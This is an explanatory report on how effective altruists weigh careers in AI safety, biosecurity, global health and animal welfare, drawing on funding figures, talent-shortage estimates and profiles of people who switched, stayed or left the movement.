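AI safety seems to have neglected training for roles outside research. In August 2025 a forum member who had spent about 30 hours studying the question counted over 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to be researchers. None of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet in a survey of 25 EA leaders on which skills were most valuable to recruit, leadership, policy expertise and media engagement came top. The forum member argued that the field was choosing its managers and campaigners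 from people who had first competed successfully as researchers, and was losing people who would have been better at those jobs.

An experienced recruiter in the comments was unconvinced, and said they would hire a researcher who had become a manager over a tech manager with an MBA, because they could teach someone to manage but couldn't teach them enough technical understanding. The reply was "You've changed my mind." So a hospital administrator shouldn't assume that management experience alone will get her hired, at least for jobs that involve choosing between research projects.

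Zurek found that operations jobs may attract hundreds of applicants and still be hard to fill. Employers usually want someone both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find juniors who are committed or experienced people who aren't. A commenter suspected that employers were looking in the wrong places, since the environmental and labour movements have decades of experience in building organisations. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes how this wastes talent, as skilled people who want to help get discouraged, need a job and find one in another field.

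Zurek had been involved in AI safety for only four months and drew heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, including MATS. But the main funder, Coefficient Giving, also reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its own staff time is the main limit on what it can do. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide assess grants in AI safety. Money is still tight in some areas, such as US lobbying, which private foundations can do little to support.

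If a new graduate didn't take a given job in AI safety, someone else would probably do it. A senior official or research manager seems more likely to fill a place that would have stayed open, provided an employer believes she can do the work.

### Money and staff in the four causes

Lucas Moore (2026) estimates in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that organisations in and around EA directed about $2 billion to charities in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. The table converts his rounded percentages into dollars and lists them beside Coefficient Giving's own spending, which his total includes.

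| Cause | All organisations, 2025 | Coefficient Giving, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | about $1 billion | about $350 million |
| Global catastrophic risks | about $600 million | about $500 million |
| AI safety (part of catastrophic risks) | no separate figure | $351 million |
| Biosecurity (part of catastrophic risks) | no separate figure | $65 million |
| Animal welfare | about $200 million | about $100 million |

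The funding gap between causes has widened in absolute terms in 2026. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety this year, six times its 2024 figure. Its biosecurity grants have grown from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million by about September. The Survival and Flourishing Fund favours AI more heavily. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of its 2025 grants at 86% and biosecurity's at 7%. Health still receives large grants. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell jointly gave $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which Coefficient Giving announced as its largest grant ever.

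These sums cover only donors influenced by or close to EA. Governments spend vastly more on health, so it looks well funded to effective altruists even when half the movement's money goes there. Animal welfare has no comparable government funding. Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* found that 211 groups in 50 countries spent $259.6 million a year helping farmed animals, about 30% more than in 2021.

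Data on staff numbers are patchier. The 2025 count of people working on AI safety was 1,100, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical work and 500 did policy, advocacy and similar work. The count relied on guesses based on organisations' websites, and it included some people at broad research institutes who had little to do with advanced AI. Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reckoned that the people focused on safety inside the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Faunalytics' *Mapping Global Animal Advocacy Spending* notes that 65% of the farmed-animal groups had fewer than ten full-time staff.

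For biosecurity, the best clue is an older survey, quoted on the forum by a biosecurity worker, in which 18% of engaged effective altruists worked on AI alignment and 4% on biosecurity. The worker compared that ratio of 4.5 with Toby Ord's estimates, which make AI three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, and concluded that more people should move to biosecurity. Cotra's midpoints make AI 12.5 times as dangerous, well above 4.5, so the case for biosecurity again depends on its being more tractable.

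AI safety is less neglected than it was when the 2022 posts appeared. By the usual formula for comparing causes, a sixfold increase in funding means each additional dollar does about a sixth as much good, unless the number of worthwhile projects grows as fast as the funding. But an additional capable person becomes more useful if funding grows faster than the number of people who can spend it well.

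### Neglected problems beyond standard AI safety

In October 2025, MacAskill urged the effective altruism movement to work on a wider set of problems, including several that AI safety usually leaves out: the welfare of AI systems, the character that companies should give them, AI's power to persuade, its use by a small group to seize power, and the governance of space. He believes that someone entering these areas would generally do more good than one more person in technical safety or safety governance.

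MacAskill's main reason is that the other problems are neglected. Technical safety researchers have fellowships to train them and, at some companies, starting pay of around $1 million a year including shares, while most of the other problems have almost no route for people who want to work on them. He suggested that about 15% of the movement, rising to 30% or more, might work mainly on problems outside its traditional causes, and that half or more might keep in mind the option of doing so in a few years.

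He also noted that few organisations employ people to work on these problems, so he expected a period in which a few people build the field while most pursue other careers and wait until it is ready. Ana may therefore find that the work is valuable and neglected but has no vacancies.

A commenter argued that once people have career capital in animal welfare, AI or any other field, the movement should be careful about pushing them to the next cause too quickly, because it could lose influence that took years to win. Charities take a long time to build, and most of the largest are over 50 years old. Philosophers and people already in AI might find it easy to move to the new problems.

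MacAskill answered that movements lose much of their potential by getting stuck on old priorities, as when environmentalists oppose nuclear power. He thought the next two decades would probably bring more change than the last two centuries, so it would be surprising if the right division of effort stayed the same. That is a good argument for the movement as a whole to shift, and newcomers can make much of that change because they would give up little. A vaccine specialist with fifteen years of contacts in health ministries would give up far more, so until someone can offer her a job that uses those contacts, she can follow MacAskill's advice by staying where she is and watching for one.

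## What people who moved, stayed or adapted have said

A search of forum posts, interviews and profiles found twelve people who had explained a choice of this kind. Only two, Holden Karnofsky and Holly Elmore, switched to AI safety from other work in effective altruism. Three came to AI safety from ordinary careers, and three chose biosecurity or were trying to get into it. One stayed in global health, two changed how they tried to help animals, and one left effective altruism. People who write about changing careers have usually changed them, so these accounts show the reasons people give, but not how common switching is or how often it turns out well.

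### Global health: a funder who left and a doctor who stayed

After GiveWell, Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. According to the Berkman Klein Center's short profile *Holden Karnofsky*, Open Philanthropy had been one of the largest funders of work on AI risk since 2015. His turn towards AI had therefore begun long before ChatGPT, and the job he was leaving already included AI work.

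In early 2023 Holden Karnofsky announced a leave of about three months from Open Philanthropy, starting on 8 March, to try working on AI safety. He was very concerned that transformative AI might arrive within the decade, although he didn't think this was more likely than not. He thought he might be able to help more directly than by making grants. He also said that building organisations suited him better than running one indefinitely.

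He had a successor ready in Alexander Berger, who already managed more than half of Open Philanthropy's staff and giving. He and his colleagues had been discussing since 2018 how the organization could run without him. In the earlier example, by contrast, Ana's replacement in global health would have been much worse at the job than she was.

Some readers of the announcement still had doubts. One pointed out that he had a lot of leverage over AI safety as the head of a large funder. Another agreed, but thought people with his knowledge were so scarce that he should apply it directly. A third asked whether spending on existential risk would decrease under Berger, who was thought to favour global health. One of the four people who made such decisions at Open Philanthropy replied that it would probably rise, partly because another big funder had collapsed and partly because their own AI timelines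 had shortened.

The leave became permanent in July, when Karnofsky (2023) said in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* that he would stay on as director of AI strategy and work only on AI. At the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he later wrote about voluntary safety commitments. He then joined the AI company Anthropic, where he helps design its Responsible Scaling Policy. This work is close to his 2023 plan to help develop safety standards that AI companies would agree to follow.

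His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, a conflict of interest he had disclosed in his writing on AI. The conflict gives readers reason to be careful with his judgement that voluntary standards are a good approach. It matters less to his argument for leaving grantmaking, which he based on AI timelines and what he was good at.

Nick Laing, who had found the 80,000 Hours announcement tone deaf, is a New Zealand doctor who has spent 12 years in northern Uganda. He decided as a student that other countries needed him more. He spent his first year as a doctor doing paperwork for three colleagues who would discuss each patient for an hour, which strengthened that view. He concluded that his leaving would make little difference to New Zealand.

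Effective altruism did change his career, but within global health. After four years of treating patients and managing rural health centres, he had grown disillusioned with big international charities, and a book about EA matched what he had seen. He compared the cost-effectiveness of ways to deliver healthcare for a master's thesis at Cambridge, and realised that tiny health centres, each run by one nurse, could probably do more good than larger facilities or his own work as a doctor. He and a Ugandan friend had already started a few. Their organisation, OneDay Health, grew from 4 centres to 60 in seven years and treated 350,000 patients.

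Laing attributes any advantage he has to living in one Ugandan community for so long and watching how aid projects worked there. He advises people who are in a strong position and making a difference to stay for a while instead of chasing the next exciting thing. He and his wife decide every three years whether to commit to another three. He doesn't compare his work with a job in AI safety, so his account can't show that staying was the better choice. But most of what he knows would be useless in an AI policy office, and a replacement would need years to learn it.

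His criticism of 80,000 Hours also softened quickly. The day after the announcement, in *NickLaing's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts he began in 2023, he thanked the organization's staff for answering critics so fully. At least five staff members had replied, and he said this helped him understand the decision, though he did not switch careers himself.

He suggests that doctors who want to follow him get two to four years of clinical experience and then do a trial of three months to a year. Paid routes are scarce, and he says more and more people fund their first posting themselves. A junior doctor who chooses global health because AI safety has too few vacancies may find few paid openings there too.

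### Animal campaigners who took their methods to AI

Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and had researched wild animal welfare at a think tank. She had been hearing about AI safety through EA for ten years without working on it. In The Inside View's interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she dates her decision to April 2023, just after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

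People in AI safety had always told Elmore that the public wouldn't understand the issue and that politicians would think anyone who raised it was crazy. Then a YouGov poll found that 58 to 61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51%. Elmore expected people in the field to start campaigning in public. When they showed less interest than she had hoped, she did it herself and began setting up Pause AI US, which campaigns for an indefinite global pause.

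The polls made AI safety look more tractable to her and created a job that suited someone from animal advocacy. She argued that animal groups succeed by combining outside pressure with negotiation. The Humane League, for example, asks companies for welfare pledges but also holds protests, and more radical groups break into farms at night to film the animals. Companies find it easier to deal with the moderates when the alternative is worse. She thought AI safety had plenty of people working quietly with companies and governments but almost nobody pressing them publicly.

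This let her start without years of retraining, and at first she raised money for little beyond her own salary. Her first protest brought 25 people to Meta's building in San Francisco and attracted more journalists than she could easily handle. Her second, one of seven around the world before a British government summit on AI safety, got less attention than she had expected. She concluded that reporters understood a protest better when it targeted a company.

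Some people in AI safety told Elmore privately that confronting AI companies would hurt groups that needed good relations with them. Others thought she should wait for an accident to alarm the public. She answered that accidents don't produce movements unless someone has already organised people, and that there might be no accident small enough to serve as a warning. The protests show that her skills transferred, but not whether the campaign made a pause more likely or whether she would have done more good by continuing her research.

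A former campaigner at The Humane League made a similar move by founding The Midas Project. The twelve accounts don't include the founder's reasons. Several people told Elmore that they wanted to run corporate campaigns on AI by creating "a Humane League for AI", though some of them saw this as a substitute for her protests. She replied that The Humane League held protests too.

### Staying with animals and changing the work

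Someone who doesn't want to leave animal advocacy can change what they do within it. Jamie Harris's list of August 2025 sets out several ways to respond to transformative AI:

- Choose projects that help animals soon, before AI changes the world.
- Predict how AI will change things for animals and prepare for it, for instance by getting ready for faster progress on cultivated meat.
- Build up the movement's capacity, so that it can respond when the future becomes clearer.
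- Shift towards an AI safety that includes animals among those it protects.
- Do careful research on the welfare of AI systems themselves.

Choosing quick projects follows the same reasoning as the discounts that Vaintrob and West suggested to Anima International. A commenter called Karen was less convinced by this reasoning, arguing that if the world is in transition, the most important work may be the hardest to measure, such as influencing the assumptions that people build into new technology and economic rules. Her examples included getting animal welfare into whatever measures of economic success come next. Harris asked for specifics, but hers were fairly general. Advocates who took up this work would find it hard to know whether they were succeeding.

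One animal campaigner described making such a shift in 2026. They had spent most of their first decade of activism trying to change public opinion, and had come to doubt that this worked. Without transformative AI, they expected the number of animals on factory farms to keep rising, and thought the best result by 2100 would be farms mostly free of battery cages and a few other cruel practices. If transformative AI did arrive, they thought almost everything about animals' future would depend on how it turned out. They began calling themselves an AI alignment researcher and campaigner specialising in animal welfare.

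The campaigner's team changed its work as well as its label, and started testing whether AI models consider animals during realistic tasks as well as when asked ethical questions. They had first assumed that advocates should lobby AI companies to train models to value animals. Beth Barnes of METR, which evaluates AI models, pointed out that this might encourage every other interest group to lobby too, and that many of those groups were more powerful. The campaigner came to doubt the plan, but the team's research mostly restored their confidence in it.

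The campaigner also had to withdraw a promising result. After Anthropic added animal welfare to a list of values for its model Claude to weigh, newer versions of Claude scored much better on a test of harm to animals. The campaigner first credited the added line, but after more research thought Anthropic's general approach to teaching values was the more likely cause. If so, persuading other companies to add a similar line might achieve very little. This makes the middle course look riskier than it sounds, because an animal welfare specialist who moves into AI work is a beginner again in part of the job.

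The case for staying also depends on whether animal charities need more people. Lauren Mee started the group now called Animal Advocacy Careers because she believed that recruiting talented people into charities was one of the best ways to help animals. Six years later she no longer believed it. Her best estimate was that animal charities worldwide offered fewer than 20 jobs a year in which one more excellent person would make a large difference, though she said some people might argue for 50. Twenty jobs would be about one for every ten of the 211 groups that Stray Dog Institute counted.

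Her figure is an informed guess based on job adverts, what employers and recruits had told her, and conversations with people outside charities. One person replied by asking whether the real shortage was of charities, managers or money. Mee thought new charities could help only to a limited extent, because funders would support only a few ideas.

She didn't conclude that animal advocates should go into AI. Her group had begun to emphasise government policy and donations. She suggested jobs with food companies, retailers and the media, where an advocate is often the only person in the room who cares about animals. She also said some charity jobs remain hard to fill, especially senior campaigning roles. Another commenter added lobbying, management, fundraising, work on fish and invertebrates, and local expertise in populous countries that the movement has neglected.

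If Mee is right, animals lose very little when a junior applicant stops applying for charity jobs, but much more when an experienced campaigner leaves. AI safety groups would most like to hire the experienced campaigners.

### Choosing biosecurity

Jeff Kaufman worked as a software engineer in order to donate. From 2009 to 2022, he and his wife, Julia Wise, gave away half their income, more than $2 million in all, according to the video interview *Jeff Kaufman* (2026). He considered biosecurity in 2017, but the people he spoke to left him thinking a programmer couldn't do much there.

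In March 2022 a friend at 80,000 Hours told Kaufman this had changed. Eleven weeks later he had left Google and started at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pandemics by sequencing genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. It aims to catch a virus that spreads for a long time before anyone has symptoms. The project needed people who could process huge amounts of data efficiently, which was close to what he had been doing for years.

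Kaufman said he had long been sceptical of work on existential risk because it was so hard to tell whether it was succeeding. By 2022 he thought it had become practical to tell in several areas, and he was most enthusiastic about preventing pandemics. He didn't explicitly compare this with AI when he announced the move, but Ajeya Cotra used a similar argument three years later when she urged generalists to leave AI for biosecurity. Kaufman also wanted an in-person job in Boston, and he thought his donations mattered less because the movement had so much more money.

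After a year, Kaufman (2023) reported in *My Mid-Career Transition into Biosecurity* that the last of these reasons had weakened, because money had become harder to find, which made donations more valuable again. He still thought he had chosen well, but said the same choice wouldn't suit everyone. He advised donors to apply for a job and ask the organisation whether it would rather have their time or their money.

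Kaufman and Wise's donations averaged about $150,000 a year, so an employer could ask whether it would rather have Kaufman or someone it could hire with that sum. Most people don't get as good a test as this. His move reduced the couple's donations by less than the full $150,000, because they kept giving away half of their smaller income.

He also gave up seniority. At Google he had led six people and his calendar was nearly full of meetings. A year later he was writing code and analysing data on a mostly independent project, and typically had three days a week without meetings. He had to learn about diseases and sequencing, but his experience in programming, planning and technical writing was still useful. By 2026 he was running the project, now called SecureBio Detection.

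Kaufman had chosen the observatory because he thought its staff were good but too academic and had too little experience building things quickly. He had also been writing in public for years, so people in the field knew what to expect of him. An engineer with the same skills but no reputation might have had a harder time. A side project on air filters hadn't helped him much.

In 2025 another technology worker described a similar struggle on the forum. The worker had several years of experience in a narrow technical field and was most drawn to biosecurity, having mostly ruled out AI safety because it seemed saturated and a poor match for their background. One fellowship had rejected them at the first stage, and a programme for people who want to start companies and donate the profits had done so in the final round. An adviser at 80,000 Hours had told them simply to start applying.

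The worker wondered whether to retrain in cybersecurity and switch fields later. Kaufman advised against it because most of the skills are specific to one field or the other. He mentioned that his own project had just advertised for a software engineer, and the worker applied. "Saturated" fairly described the competition for junior research posts in AI safety, but the worker's rejections show that biosecurity can be hard to enter too, even though it is neglected.

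*An AI4Chemist's Perspective on Biosecurity* describes how a chemist with more relevant experience of AI reached a similar view. The author had worked for AI start-ups, including on evaluating AI agents, but still felt like a chemist at heart. Several experts suggested biosecurity as the neighbouring field where these skills would count, and the author took a six-day introductory course. AI safety wasn't the best fit, because the author's laboratory experience was rarer than their knowledge of how to use AI.

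### Coming to AI safety from ordinary careers

Cameron Holmes spent over a decade building software for the finance industry and eventually led a team of product managers. He began giving to GiveWell's recommended charities around 2015 and met people concerned about biological risks during the COVID-19 pandemic. His worry about AI grew over several years while he balanced a family and a full-time job. In January 2025 he became a research manager at MATS.

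Jim joined the same organisation that June as operations director. *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact* (2025) describes how conversations with his son drew him in late in his career. He looked for the job by building relationships and testing where his existing strengths were useful, rather than starting with job adverts. Both men took the kind of experienced role that AI safety employers say they lack people for, and neither had to become a researcher first.

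Another mid-career entrant, writing in *To the Bat Mobile*, relied more on other people's judgement. They had learned from EA that some projects do up to 100 times as much good as others with the same resources, and then looked for the problem where their career would count most. Large numbers of AI scientists took the risk seriously, and Toby Ord rated AI as more dangerous than climate change or nuclear war. Relying on expert judgement is a reasonable way for an outsider to choose a cause, but it doesn't show which job to take.

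When someone leaves finance for AI safety, work on malaria and hen welfare loses almost nothing, except perhaps some donations. A health specialist who made the same move would have to subtract the good she was already doing from whatever she achieved in AI safety. Her seniority would not necessarily make the change simple either. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy, technology and operations described entering AI safety as their most complicated career transition.

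### Leaving the movement

In *Why I'm leaving*, MRo (2024) gave up the EA label because the movement's priorities had changed. MRo had joined because EA used evidence to help living beings, and had watched attention move from concrete projects to existential risks and then to research on how possible technologies might affect hypothetical beings. MRo accepted that the reasoning was serious, but thought a movement that kept pursuing larger benefits at ever smaller probabilities would lose its soul. MRo also thought that a movement that valued recruitment and fundraising above results might become "an intellectual pyramid scheme".

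MRo's post never mentions AI by name, and it also includes a complaint that people with questionable views were exploiting the forum's openness. MRo planned to keep donating to projects with concrete results, so the charities may have lost nothing when MRo left the movement. A doctor or campaigner who feels the same way could leave EA and keep her job.

MRo was judging by what was publicly visible, and admitted that concrete projects still existed. About 1,850 people rated causes in the movement's 2024 survey, and global health and AI risks tied for first. About 70% of respondents thought each should be a top or near-top priority. Animal welfare and AI were the only causes whose ratings had risen since 2022.

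People who were more involved favoured AI more strongly. Those who called themselves highly engaged would give 39% of the movement's resources to long-term causes, including AI, and 30% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged members would give 30% to long-term causes and 46% to near-term help. MRo, who had never been very active, had good reason to feel that the most involved members wanted something different.

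The surveys contain less information about careers. In *EA Survey 2020* (Moss, 2021), 44% of respondents said they had changed their career plans because of EA principles. That figure includes anyone who changed plans, such as a student who had never worked in any cause, so it doesn't measure how many people moved from work on health or animals to AI. In 2024, 15% said that earning money to donate was their main career strategy for having an impact, up from 10% in 2022. The share still deciding fell from 20% to 14%, perhaps because fewer respondents were students.
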